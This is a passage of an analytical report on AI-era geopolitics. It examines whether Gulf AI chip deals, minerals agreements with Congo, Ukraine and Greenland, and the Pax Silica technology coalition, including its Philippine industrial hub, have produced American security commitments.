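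In November an espionage scandal at Nvidia threatened this supply. According to Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after reports of affairs, including one with a suspected Chinese spy. He returned on 22 November. Washington tightened its export controls, and Nvidia stopped allowing shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers to Four SE Asian Nations* (2026).

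On 23 November, Washington agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). American companies will run up to 200,000 of them in Qatari data centres, and Qai will get the rest. In November 2025 Washington had authorised only 35,000 each for G42 and Humain, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), but those were first approvals, while Qatar's covers two years. Humain plans to run about 27,000 Nvidia chips on 84 megawatts, or roughly 3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 300,000 chips would need about 0.9 gigawatts, nearly as much as Stargate UAE.

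Congress could still interfere. The scandal helped members of both parties who want to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to check more carefully who used the chips. Essaid (2026) suggests in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that uncertainty in Washington could even give Gulf technology companies an edge.

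The Qatar deal contains strict security terms, all of which bind Qatar. They cover physical and remote access to the chips and checks on customers, and are meant to prevent unauthorised people from obtaining or using the chips. The Commerce Department's announcement mentions a long history of security cooperation but contains no new defence commitment.

### If the world needs less oil

The war has shown that Gulf oil still matters to the United States, although Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy treats the Middle East as less important than before, partly because America exports more energy than it imports. The closure of Hormuz cut exports from Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait by an estimated 6.7 million barrels a day, and the US Navy is still in the Gulf. As long as oil is priced on a world market, an American president will have some reason to care about the strait.

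That reason will weaken if China and other Asian buyers keep switching to electric cars. The Gulf states would then have to rely on their other claims to American protection, which include bases, arms purchases, investments and a common enemy in Iran. Several would survive a fall in the importance of oil, but the bases would be at greater risk because many were set up to guard the oil.

Data centres might eventually fill part of the gap. Gause compares AI companies with the American oil companies that built the Saudi industry from the 1930s, and thinks real economic interdependence would be a surer sign of commitment than an executive order. If the comparison is sound, this may take a long time. American companies had been in Saudi Arabia for about a decade before Washington gave the kingdom wartime aid, and for more than forty years before the Carter Doctrine.

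AI will probably give the Gulf states less protection than oil did. An oil state owned what it sold, and could sell it to someone else if its protector lost interest. A Gulf data centre runs on American chips that become outdated within a few years, and Washington decides whether its owners can buy replacements. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could turn to Chinese suppliers, but Chinese chips are less advanced, and switching would endanger the American ties meant to keep them safe.

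The other reason is that the Gulf's AI plans depend on oil. State funds built from oil and gas revenue are paying for much of the construction. If the world's demand for oil fell quickly, the Gulf states would have less money for data centres just when they most needed a new reason for Washington to defend them.

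## Are critical minerals producing new security commitments?

Ukraine in 2024 and Congo in 2025 offered Washington minerals in the hope of American protection. Both signed investment agreements that contain no promise to defend them. To help Congo, the United States threatened the rebels and imposed sanctions on their Rwandan backers, but it sent no troops, and the war was still going on in December 2026. Most of the minerals in these deals go into batteries, aircraft and power lines, and AI hardware uses fairly little of them.

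### What Congo offered and what it signed

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more cobalt than any other country and is one of the largest copper producers. In January and February 2025 the March 23 Movement (M23), a rebel group backed by Rwanda, captured Goma and Bukavu, the capitals of two eastern provinces. President Félix Tshisekedi's government then hired Washington lobbyists on a one-year, $1.4 million contract to promote "defense security and critical mineral diplomacy", according to Africa Confidential's *Tshisekedi inks lobbying deal to bag minerals deal with Trump*.

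In FARA (2025), a filing under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, the lobbyists proposed exclusive American access to Congo's deposits and American bases "in key zones to protect strategic resources". The United States would also train and equip the Congolese army, and direct cooperation between the two countries would replace the United Nations peacekeepers. A companion filing, FARA (2025), would have given American firms control of a deep-water port at Banana, on the Atlantic. Mining Weekly's *Congo courts Trump for strategic minerals tie-up as war looms* (2025) reported that Congo made a similar offer in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

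The United States began by brokering peace between Congo and Rwanda, which signed the *Peace Agreement Between the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2025) on 27 June. Rubio signed only as a witness, so the United States took on no duty to enforce it. Trump said the deal gave the United States "a lot of the mineral rights" from Congo, according to Africanews (2025), which also noted that M23 had taken no part in the negotiations.

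On 4 December 2025 the Congolese and Rwandan presidents came to Washington to confirm the agreement. The two governments also signed other deals that day, and Eickhoff notes that the whole set is now known as the "Washington Accords". IPIS's *Thorny issues risk jeopardising the US-brokered peace deal* lists a strategic partnership and a security memorandum between the United States and Congo, and an economic framework between the United States and Rwanda. The United States therefore had an economic agreement with each side of the war. If it can do business with both, its interest in minerals gives it a reason to want peace but little reason to defend Congo.

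The strategic partnership took effect on signature and is part of the official American treaty series. The draft text in allAfrica's *Strategic Partnership Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* binds Congo much more tightly than the United States:

| Subject | What Congo must do | What the United States must do |
|---|---|---|
| New mining projects | Give American companies the right to make the first offer | "Consider the feasibility" of supporting the projects |
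| Taxes | Change its law within twelve months | Nothing |
| Security | "Explore" a security memorandum and ways to protect mineral sites | The same |
| Money | Nothing specific | Nothing: the text obliges neither side to spend |

American companies have three months to bid for a project. A company that bids gets another three months to negotiate, renewable once, before companies from "aligned" countries get a chance. To receive the best terms, a project must also limit the share held by owners who are neither American nor aligned. The limit starts at 40% and falls to 10% after twenty years. It is presumably aimed at Chinese companies, which run several of Congo's biggest copper and cobalt mines.

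The United States or Congo can end their agreement on five years' notice. A member can leave the North Atlantic Treaty on one year's notice, so the Congo agreement is harder to leave, but it commits the parties to far less. It also names Congo a "strategic partner", a title that, unlike "major non-NATO ally", carries no fixed privileges in American law. The separate security memorandum may go further on training or intelligence, but governments normally use such memoranda to record their intentions and seldom to create a duty to fight.

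### What happened when the fighting continued

M23 captured Uvira, a city on the border with Burundi, within days of the ceremony in Washington. The rebels withdrew after the United States threatened to retaliate, according to The Daily Herald's *Trump ally Prince sent men, drones to help Congo's army*. Their withdrawal is the best evidence that Congo gained some protection from its agreements.

It is hard to say how much of that protection was due to the minerals. The attack had embarrassed Trump, who had just announced that he was succeeding where others had failed. The United States had also helped Congo against M23 before, without a minerals deal. In 2012 and 2013 the Obama administration suspended some military aid to Rwanda and pressed its president, Paul Kagame, to stop supporting the group. M23 collapsed in November 2013 under attack from the Congolese army and a United Nations brigade.

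In March 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Rwanda's entire army and four senior officers. *Treasury Sanctions Rwanda Officials, Condemns Blatant Violations of Washington Peace Accords* accused the army of fighting alongside M23 rebels with thousands of troops, drones and air defences. In October the Treasury added Rwanda's defence ministry and Zigama, a bank that serves its security forces. Officials accused Zigama of paying for weapons and said one of its branches had helped move gold from rebel territory to the Rwandan capital, according to Newsroom America's *US Sanctions Rwandan Defence Ministry and Bank Over M23 Support* (2026). These are fairly severe measures against a government that had signed an economic deal with the United States ten months earlier. Rwanda denies backing the rebels and says it is defending itself against Hutu militias in Congo.

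The only American fighters known to have gone to the front were private contractors. Congo had hired a company owned by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater and a supporter of Trump, to improve tax collection from its mines. In January 2026 Prince's men went to Uvira with drones to help Congolese special forces secure the city. The State Department said it had no contracts with Prince, but a senior Congolese security official described the operation as "in line with the minerals-for-security deal". The Congolese also hoped that M23 would hesitate to attack men with American connections.

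That hope faded in September 2026, when an ambush killed or wounded about 20 members of a team linked to Prince's company, including a well-known former American special forces soldier, who was shot in the leg. Sources blamed M23, but nobody has independently confirmed this, according to allAfrica's *American Mercenaries Ambushed in Eastern DR Congo, 20 Dead or Wounded* (2026). Behalal (2026) argues in *Violence for Sale* that Congo is prolonging the war by outsourcing its defence to such companies, the Ugandan army and local militias, because all of them can profit from disorder.

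Neither the Washington agreement nor a separate ceasefire that Qatar arranged between Congo and M23 has held. Human Rights Watch concluded in February, in *End to Abuses Still Distant in DR Congo* (2026), that the accords had produced "little more than paper promises". Congo and Rwanda were due to meet again in Switzerland on 19 November but still disagreed about the terms of Rwanda's withdrawal, according to Africa Intelligence's *Behind the Washington agreement* (2026). In early December the rebels took the town of Luvungi and advanced on Uvira for a second time, and at least 6,000 people fled to Burundi. Onesphore Sematumba of the International Crisis Group said in ABC News' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026) that the Americans had imposed a text on parties who "weren't truly convinced", and that sanctions had not brought peace.

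The minerals side of the partnership has done better, though slowly. In October the Swiss trader Mercuria announced that it had delivered a trial shipment of 12,000 tonnes of Congolese copper to the new American minerals reserve. Congo changed its tax law ahead of the deadline and signed a concession for its section of the Lobito railway, which carries ore through Angola to the Atlantic. But allAfrica's *Un an après l'accord stratégique avec les États-Unis* (2026) points out that the two governments gave no figure for investment or jobs when they met in Paris in November. The main American loan for the railway, $553 million, pays for the port and track in Angola, and the Biden administration announced it a year before the partnership began.

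Congo can export copper while the war continues partly because the mines are far from the fighting. Its copper and cobalt come mostly from the south-east, around the old province of Katanga, where Western paratroopers intervened in 1978. M23 is fighting hundreds of kilometres to the north, and the most valuable mines it holds, at Rubaya, produce coltan, the ore of tantalum. The United States can therefore get most of what it wants from Congo without driving M23 from the territory it holds. A rebel advance on the copper belt would be a much harder test of the partnership.

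### Ukraine's minerals and its guarantee

Ukraine made the first offer in October 2024, when President Volodymyr Zelensky presented a "victory plan" that invited allies to jointly develop its lithium, titanium and uranium. He hoped that countries with investments in these deposits would want to keep Russia away from them.

The Trump administration at first saw Ukraine's minerals as repayment for past aid. In February 2025 it presented a draft agreement that claimed half of Ukraine's resource income and offered no protection, and Trump spoke of getting $500 billion worth. Zelensky refused to sign without security guarantees. At the White House on 28 February, he argued on camera with Trump and Vice-President J. D. Vance about whether Russia would keep a ceasefire that nobody enforced, and left without a deal. Washington then stopped arms deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week.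 Ukraine's need for weapons gave the United States much more leverage than any the minerals gave Ukraine.

The agreement of 30 April 2025 was more favourable to Ukraine. It set up a joint investment fund, and Ukraine pays in half of the state's income from new licences for 57 resources, including oil and gas. Ukraine keeps ownership of the deposits and owes nothing for past aid. The United States can count the value of new military aid as a contribution to the fund. That makes future aid easier to justify to American voters, but the agreement does not require any. The two governments described a "long-term strategic alignment" and made no promise of defence.

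Vance had argued in March that giving Americans "economic upside" in Ukraine would deter Russia better than foreign troops. This idea had a small test in August 2025, when Russian missiles hit a factory in western Ukraine that belonged to Flex, an American electronics company. Trump said he was not happy, and no American reprisal followed. American companies had also owned plenty of property in Ukraine before Russia invaded in 2022. Like Iran's attacks on Amazon, these cases suggest that commercial property alone does little to deter an enemy who has already decided to fight.

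The fund is small for now: each government put in $75 million to start it. In January 2026 Ukraine chose a group that included TechMet, a mining company part-owned by the American government, to develop the Dobra lithium deposit, but a new mine takes many years. Russia had captured another lithium deposit, in Donetsk, in June 2025, two months after the agreement.

Ukraine and the United States negotiated guarantees separately. A 28-point American peace plan that leaked in November 2025 promised Ukraine a guarantee in return for "compensation" to the United States. It also proposed joint American and Russian projects, including rare earth mining in the Arctic. The United States was therefore seeking minerals from both Ukraine and Russia, as it had from both sides of the conflict in Central Africa.

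In Berlin that December, American negotiators offered Ukraine a guarantee modelled on NATO's, which the Senate would vote on. Zelensky said the offer was for 15 years and asked for several decades. In January 2026, Britain and France declared that they intended to send troops after a ceasefire, and Zelensky said the American document was ready to sign. The disputes were over how long the guarantee would last and whether Ukraine had to give up territory first. The minerals agreement may have helped repair Ukraine's relations with Trump in the spring of 2025, when that mattered a good deal, but if the guarantee takes effect, it will be mainly because of the war and its settlement.

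### Greenland and a guarantor that wanted more

Greenland belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, so the North Atlantic Treaty covers it. A 1951 agreement also lets the United States keep bases there. The United States was therefore already committed to protecting the island before Trump first tried to buy it in 2019. He renewed his push for ownership in December 2024 and for a year refused to rule out force.

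Trump's administration gave inconsistent accounts of whether it wanted Greenland for its minerals. Mike Waltz, the first national security adviser of Trump's second term, said in January 2025 that the interest in Greenland was about critical minerals and natural resources. In December 2025 Trump said the United States needed Greenland for national security, not minerals. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that supported Denmark. At Davos he ruled out using force and dropped the tariff threat after announcing a "framework" with NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte. He said the framework would involve mineral rights as well as missile defence.

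Greenland's leaders said throughout that American mining companies were welcome but the island was not for sale. The island had large deposits of rare earths but no working rare earth mine, because the ore is remote and costly to process. Owning the territory would not have solved either problem. The minerals look like an extra argument for something Trump wanted anyway.

Greenland also provides an older and better example of a mineral bringing protection. In 1940 it had the world's only large mine of natural cryolite, which was used to smelt aluminium for aircraft. After Germany occupied Denmark, the United States supplied a gun and armed guards for the mine, and in April 1941 it took on the defence of the whole island. Cryolite was only one reason, since the United States also wanted weather stations and airfields on the route to Britain. Manufacturers later replaced natural cryolite with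 a synthetic version, and the mine closed in 1987. The American base stayed because its purpose by then was to watch for Soviet missiles.

### Russian soldiers and Chinese buyers

Russia has gone further than the United States in fighting for governments that give it access to mines. In 2018 it sent military instructors to the Central African Republic, most of them from Wagner, a private military company. Businesses linked to Wagner then obtained rights to mine gold and diamonds, including at Ndassima, the country's largest gold mine. When rebels advanced on the capital in January 2021, Russian fighters and Rwandan soldiers helped stop them. President Faustin-Archange Touadéra is still in power largely because of that help.

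Russia provided real protection against attack, but not because it needed the gold. It is one of the world's largest gold producers. Revenue from the mines paid for the soldiers, and Moscow also gained influence at France's expense. In Mali, Wagner worked mostly for cash, which American officials estimated at about $10 million a month.

Paid protection can be limited. Rebels and jihadists killed dozens of Wagner's men in northern Mali in July 2024. The Africa Corps, which the Russian defence ministry runs, replaced Wagner in June 2025 and took a less aggressive role. Neither force was large enough to defeat the insurgency. The arrangement protects a ruler more than a country, and AI hardware doesn't especially need any of the minerals involved.

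China comes closer to real dependence on Myanmar. Mines in Kachin State, on the Chinese border, produce roughly half of the world's heavy rare earths, the scarcer kinds that keep magnets working at high temperatures. China refines the ore. In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel group fighting Myanmar's military government, captured the main mining area from a militia allied with the government.

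China closed border crossings rather than helping one side secure the mines, as a state that protects its suppliers might have done. It then resumed buying from the mines' new owners. According to people involved, Chinese officials later threatened to stop buying the rebels' rare earths unless the rebels gave up trying to capture Bhamo, a town the army still held. China wanted the government to survive because it feared chaos on the border and had pipelines to protect.

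China could take this risk because it was almost the only buyer, so the rebels needed its money more urgently than it needed their ore. In neighbouring Shan State, newer mines operate under the guard of the United Wa State Army, a militia that China has armed for decades, since before the mines existed. An outside power deals with whoever holds the site, as with the lootable resources that Findley and Marineau studied.

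### How much of this AI needs

In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that by 2030 data centres would use about 2% of the current supply of copper, about 3% of rare earths and more than 10% of gallium. AI has grown quickly since then, so these figures may be too low. They also cover all data centres, not only those used for AI.

| Mineral | Use in AI hardware and data centres | Main uses elsewhere | Where it appears in these cases |
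|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power supplies and optical links | LEDs, radar and radio chips | China; planned in Australia |
| Germanium | Optical fibre | Infrared sights, solar cells for satellites | China; some in Congo |
| Tantalum | Tiny capacitors on circuit boards | Phones, jet engine alloys | Eastern Congo, Rwanda |
| Copper | Cables and power equipment | Buildings, grids, cars | South-eastern Congo |
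| Rare earths | Magnets in hard drives and fans; polishing and coatings in fabs | Magnets in cars, wind turbines and weapons | China, Myanmar, Greenland |
| Cobalt | Very thin layers inside some chips | Batteries, jet engines | South-eastern Congo |
| Lithium and graphite | Backup batteries | Electric cars | Ukraine |
| Titanium | Very thin layers inside chips | Aircraft, paint pigment | Ukraine |

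Copper is the only one of these minerals that AI needs in bulk. A common industry estimate is that data centres need 27 tonnes of it per megawatt of capacity. At that rate, Congo's trial shipment would be enough to build about 440 megawatts. Building 10 gigawatts in a year would take 270,000 tonnes, around 1% of the copper the world refines annually. Chile, Peru and many other countries also sell copper, so data-centre companies have no particular reason to care who governs eastern Congo.

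Gallium, germanium and tantalum are harder for the chip industry to replace, but it uses tiny quantities that are cheap to stockpile. Weapons makers have more reason to worry about rare earths than AI companies do, because a modern fighter jet contains hundreds of kilograms of them.

### When the dominant supplier is a rival

A security guarantee protects a supply from a third party that might cut it off, but for most minerals in short supply, the country most likely to do that is the one that refines them. For example, the United States cannot protect its gallium supply by defending China, which refines the metal, and it could not realistically seize the refineries there.

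China has tightened its control over mineral exports in steps. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for seven rare earths in April 2025. Its October 2025 rules would have covered foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review of sales for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. In November, after Trump and Xi agreed a truce, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences. China took each step in response to American tariffs or chip controls, or shortly before talks.

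China can also use minerals to discourage other countries' security commitments. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for Japan to use force alongside an ally. Two months later China banned sales to Japan's military of all goods with both civilian and military uses, including several rare earths. Japan's government did not withdraw the remark. Still, a country considering whether to help defend a chip producer now has to take into account the minerals it would lose.

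Washington has responded by paying for supply that China cannot reach. The amounts below are those announced at the time of each decision:

| Measure | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vault, a reserve of minerals for manufacturers | February 2026 | About $12 billion, of which $10 billion is a government loan |
| Money in the 2025 budget law | July 2025 | $2 billion for the military stockpile and $5 billion to invest in supply |
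| MP Materials, owner of the main American rare earth mine | July 2025 | $400 million in shares, a $150 million loan and a guaranteed price for ten years |
| Korea Zinc's planned smelter in Tennessee | December 2025 | $7.4 billion in total, part of it from the American government |
| Agreement with Australia | October 2025 | At least $1 billion from each government within six months |

The guaranteed price is meant to stop Chinese producers from selling so cheaply that a new mine elsewhere goes bankrupt and buyers depend on China again. The Pentagon promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for the two rare earths used most in magnets. If the market price were $60, the government would pay the other $50. On 3,000 tonnes a year, that would come to $150 million, far less than the cost of keeping a fleet or an army near a foreign mine.

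These projects are mostly in the United States or in countries it already has to defend. Australia, like South Korea, has had a defence treaty with the United States since the early 1950s, and none of the deals strengthened either treaty. Existing alliances seem to attract the projects by making a country a safer place to put a refinery. Congo has far richer copper and cobalt deposits than most American allies, but investors there have to consider rebels, bad railways and the possibility that Washington will lose interest.

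The Australian agreement also includes the project most relevant to AI, a gallium plant in Western Australia that could produce up to 100 tonnes a year. The world makes well under 1,000 tonnes of primary gallium a year. The plant could supply roughly as much as the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. It would recover the metal at an existing alumina refinery, in a country the United States has protected for 75 years.

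## Are technology coalitions such as Pax Silica becoming security alliances?

Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, is not a security alliance, and a year after its launch there is little sign that it is becoming one. Its founding declaration contains no promise to defend anyone. Most of its members had a defence pact with the United States when they joined, and the others have not gained one since. The Philippines is the hardest case for this view, because it plans a huge industrial hub near bases that American troops can use.

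### What the members have signed

The *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025 is only about 500 words long, and many of its sentences begin with "we believe", "we recognize" or "we seek". The governments that signed it want to reduce "excessive dependencies", build trusted data networks and protect sensitive technologies. They also intend to strengthen "economic and national security cooperation", but their examples are action against unfair trade practices and closer checks on foreign investment. The text contains no sum of money, no deadline and no reference to armed attack. (The line about the 21st century running on compute comes from American publicity for the launch and is not in the declaration itself.)

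*Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) described the declaration as non-binding. The European Commission later confirmed that it has no legal force, according to a Euronews report relayed by a Chinese state newspaper in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026).

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at its launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, 25 had signed, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Ten of them joined in one week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The total seems to leave out the European Union, although the Commission signed on its behalf that same week. A larger figure of 35 countries refers to a separate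 statement on AI policy. Estonia, for example, signed that statement but is only an observer in the coalition, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed the San Francisco Declaration. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days, but an article published on 3 December still counted ten signatories.

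The ten governments agreed on two kinds of assets to protect: sensitive technology, including the materials and know-how behind it, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications. They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure shipping and industrial hubs, and the security of the technology.

The coalition comes closest to the language of an alliance in the San Francisco Declaration, whose signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", as quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Members of the North Atlantic Treaty, by comparison, agree to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Vigilance can mean warning each other about theft or sabotage, which is useful but far short of fighting. The State Department's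 account of the new commitments covers coordinating, enforcing national rules and resisting economic coercion, but does not mention helping a signatory under attack.

Even the economic commitments are loose. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), noted that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, told the *Financial Times* that what mattered was the signatories' agreement to treat the security of these assets as a shared responsibility.

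Pax Silica's funding is small and uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund. In August it invited bids for up to $50 million to build a "Silicon Highway", an AI-assisted system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. The official listing for that project put its estimated funding at $0. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no public record that the department had spent anything on either. The full $250 million would be about a thousandth of the $265 billion in TSMC's latest plans for Arizona.

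### A supplier without an ordinary seat

Taiwan makes most of the chips the coalition exists to secure, but it has never signed the declaration as an ordinary member. The State Department left it off a list of participants before the first summit. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported that Helberg then insisted Taiwan "was at the table". In January 2026 American and Taiwanese representatives signed a separate joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles, according to Taipei Times (2026). By late 2026 Taiwan was an observer, like Canada and Estonia, and was not among the ten countries that signed in San Francisco.

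The United States probably used a separate statement to include Taiwan without asking other countries to treat it as a state. Of the 25 signatories, only Paraguay formally recognises Taiwan, and most of the others would hesitate to sign an intergovernmental document beside it.

Pax Silica did not bring Taiwan any closer to a security guarantee. The Stimson Center describes the joint statement as an agreement to promote prosperity, economic security and technological progress, and Asia Times judged that Pax Silica offered nothing new on the Taiwan issue. A coalition preparing to defend the chip supply would probably start with Taiwan, where an attack would do the most damage. But it might also leave Taiwan out to avoid provoking China, so the omission is only modest evidence about the members' intentions.

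### Does membership follow dependence or alliances?

The table groups members by what they supply and compares their American commitments before and after they joined.

| Member | Main contribution | US defence pact before joining | Change in US military commitment since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Silicon wafers, pure materials, chipmaking machines | Yes, since 1951 | None known |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Yes, since 1953 | None known |
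| Netherlands (status unclear) | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Yes, NATO | None known |
| Australia | Critical minerals | Yes, since 1951 | None known |
| Britain | Finance, technical standards, intelligence | Yes, NATO | None known |
| Israel | Chip design, military AI, venture capital | No | Fought Iran alongside the United States in 2026, still without a treaty |
| Singapore | Finance and logistics | No | None known |
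| India | Chip designers, mineral processing | No | None known |
| Qatar | Gas, helium, money | No, but an executive order from 2025 | None known |
| UAE | Money and energy | No | Easier access to chips and military equipment, but no new promise |
| Philippines | Minerals, electronics assembly, land for a hub | Yes, since 1951 | None traceable to the coalition |
| Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Sweden | Mainly industrial and telecoms equipment, metals | Yes, NATO | None known |
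| Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay | Lithium, copper, chip packaging, the Panama Canal | Yes, the Rio Treaty | None known |
| Kazakhstan | Uranium and other minerals | No; it belongs to a Russian-led defence pact | None known |

Leaving out the Netherlands and the United States, 18 of the 24 members had a defence pact with Washington when they signed. The United States has such pacts with roughly 50 countries, about a quarter of the world's countries, so its allies are heavily over-represented. This is still true without the six Latin American countries, whose treaty has had little military force for decades.

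Dependence predicts membership less well. Taiwan is only an observer, and Malaysia, a major chip-packaging centre, is not a member. El Salvador, which supplies almost nothing that AI needs, is a full member. But an alliance doesn't guarantee membership. France, a NATO ally with a sizeable chip industry, has stayed out. French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to the Euronews report that Tao cites.

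Dependence better explains the choice of founding members. According to an academic quoted by Fortune (2025), Washington chose Japan and South Korea because they are central to advanced chipmaking, and Australia for its minerals. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argued that Washington wanted only countries with control over the most advanced technology, and that India and several South-East Asian countries did not qualify. But India signed in February 2026, and by the summer the coalition had become much broader than that explanation would predict.

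### Allies that hold the chokepoints

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are the members whose factories would be hardest to replace. South Korea makes AI memory, the Netherlands is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and two Japanese firms make about half of the world's silicon wafers, the discs on which fabs print chips.

None of the three has gained a stronger American promise of protection as AI made these products more valuable. In December 2025 Congress restricted spending on cutting American forces in South Korea below 28,500. The memory shortage probably wasn't the reason, since Congress had imposed the same limit in 2019, when few people were worried about AI memory.

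Security guarantees have mostly influenced the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, rather than the reverse. The Elcano Royal Institute describes how Washington pressed ASML to stop selling its advanced machines to China, and pressed South Korean firms to limit memory sales and the upgrading of their Chinese plants. American rules against exporting goods made with American technology gave Washington much of this power, but the allies already relied on American protection, which probably helped too.

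Sources disagree about whether and when the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute says it was a formal member from the start, Fortune called it a non-signatory, and Tao lists it among the countries that announced their participation in June 2026. That summer, Dutch officials and companies worried about further limits on ASML's exports. Because NATO already protects the Netherlands, the sales it could lose through the coalition outweigh the security it could gain.

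The Pax Silica declaration obliges members to do little for one another. A month after Japan signed it, China banned exports to the Japanese military. The coalition opposes this kind of economic coercion, but the declaration did not require any other member to share its minerals or retaliate.

### Members without a treaty

If Pax Silica were producing new security guarantees, they should appear first among the members that had none. India is one of these members, but it has shown little interest in a guarantee. It has avoided formal alliances since independence and still uses many Russian weapons. According to Asia Society (2026), India brings chip-design talent, mineral processing and political weight as a member of the Quad, its security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. India wants investment and technology from the coalition, and a defence pact would limit its freedom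 to deal with Moscow.

Singapore has let American ships and aircraft use its bases since 1990, without a treaty. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Countries preparing to fight on one side would be unlikely to join both.

Qatar and the UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, and within two months Iran was bombing both countries, including Amazon's data centres in the UAE. The declaration did not require Japan, Britain or any other signatory to help them. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reported that both countries nevertheless signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. This suggests that they valued the coalition for something other than protection. Qatar's large allocation of American chips came eight days after it signed the second declaration.

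The Elcano Royal Institute expects membership to bring preferential access. It distinguishes allies, which help make the technology, from clients, which only buy it, and predicts that allies would come first in a shortage. However, the signatories have promised only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access.

### The Philippine hub

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and agreed to host the coalition's first infrastructure project, a 4,000-acre (16-square-kilometre) zone for chip and AI manufacturing at New Clark City in Tarlac province. In August, the Philippine Senate heard a forecast of 200,000 direct jobs and about $70 billion of investment over ten years.

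Those numbers work out to $350,000 of investment per job. TSMC's earlier plan to invest $65 billion in Arizona included about 6,000 permanent jobs, or more than $10 million per job. The Philippine zone would therefore have to do mostly assembly and packaging, unless the jobs forecast is far too high. Other countries can do that work, so even a successful hub would be much easier to replace than Taiwan's fabs.

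The hub has unusually close connections to the American military. New Clark City stands on land that was once part of the Clark Air Base reservation. American forces left Clark in 1991 after a volcano buried it in ash, and left the country the next year because the Philippine Senate had rejected a new lease for their naval base. A 2014 agreement let them return to Philippine bases, and they now have access to nine, including two in provinces that border Tarlac, where New Clark City is.

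In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, Karl Ragas argues that the hub would bring the Philippines protection. He contends that secure supply chains are worthless if the sea routes between their parts are vulnerable. In his view, by becoming an important link, the Philippines would oblige the United States and its allies to become more involved in its South China Sea dispute with China. It could then use its economic importance to obtain firmer defence commitments.

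This argument has several problems. Finished chips are light and valuable and usually travel by air, so the hub would need the sea mainly for fuel, minerals and heavy equipment. Ragas also cites the success of Taiwan's chip diplomacy, but Taiwan has no security guarantee, even though its chip industry is far more important than the Philippines'. The Philippines already has a guarantee from the United States. Under their 1951 treaty, each country regards an armed attack on the other in the Pacific as dangerous to its own safety and undertakes to act. The treaty would cover an attack on a factory in Luzon whatever the factory made.

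The hub could still affect how willing an American president is to act. This would be hard to detect because the commitment was already growing. Washington confirmed in 2019 that the treaty applied in the South China Sea, and it gained access to four of the nine bases in 2023. China's behaviour at sea and Luzon's closeness to Taiwan explain both steps, which came years before anyone proposed the hub.

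Many Filipinos oppose the project. More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people protested in November, when Trump was in the country for a regional summit. Maxwell reports fears that the project will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that the project could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, about as much as five large fabs.

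Sovereignty is another grievance. In May the head of the state agency that owns the land said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that the government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. An enclave under American law would have looked more like a base, and an attack on it might have been harder for Washington to ignore. The Philippine Senate's 1991 vote against extending the American lease at Subic Bay shows that public hostility can end such arrangements.

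Opponents also warn that the hub could become a target in a war between the United States and China. Iran's attacks on Amazon make this plausible, though China would have stronger reasons to strike the bases nearby. China is more likely to apply pressure short of war. During a 2012 dispute over a shoal, it held up Philippine bananas at its ports, and it could also hold up the minerals and components the hub would need.

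### Can a trade club become an alliance?

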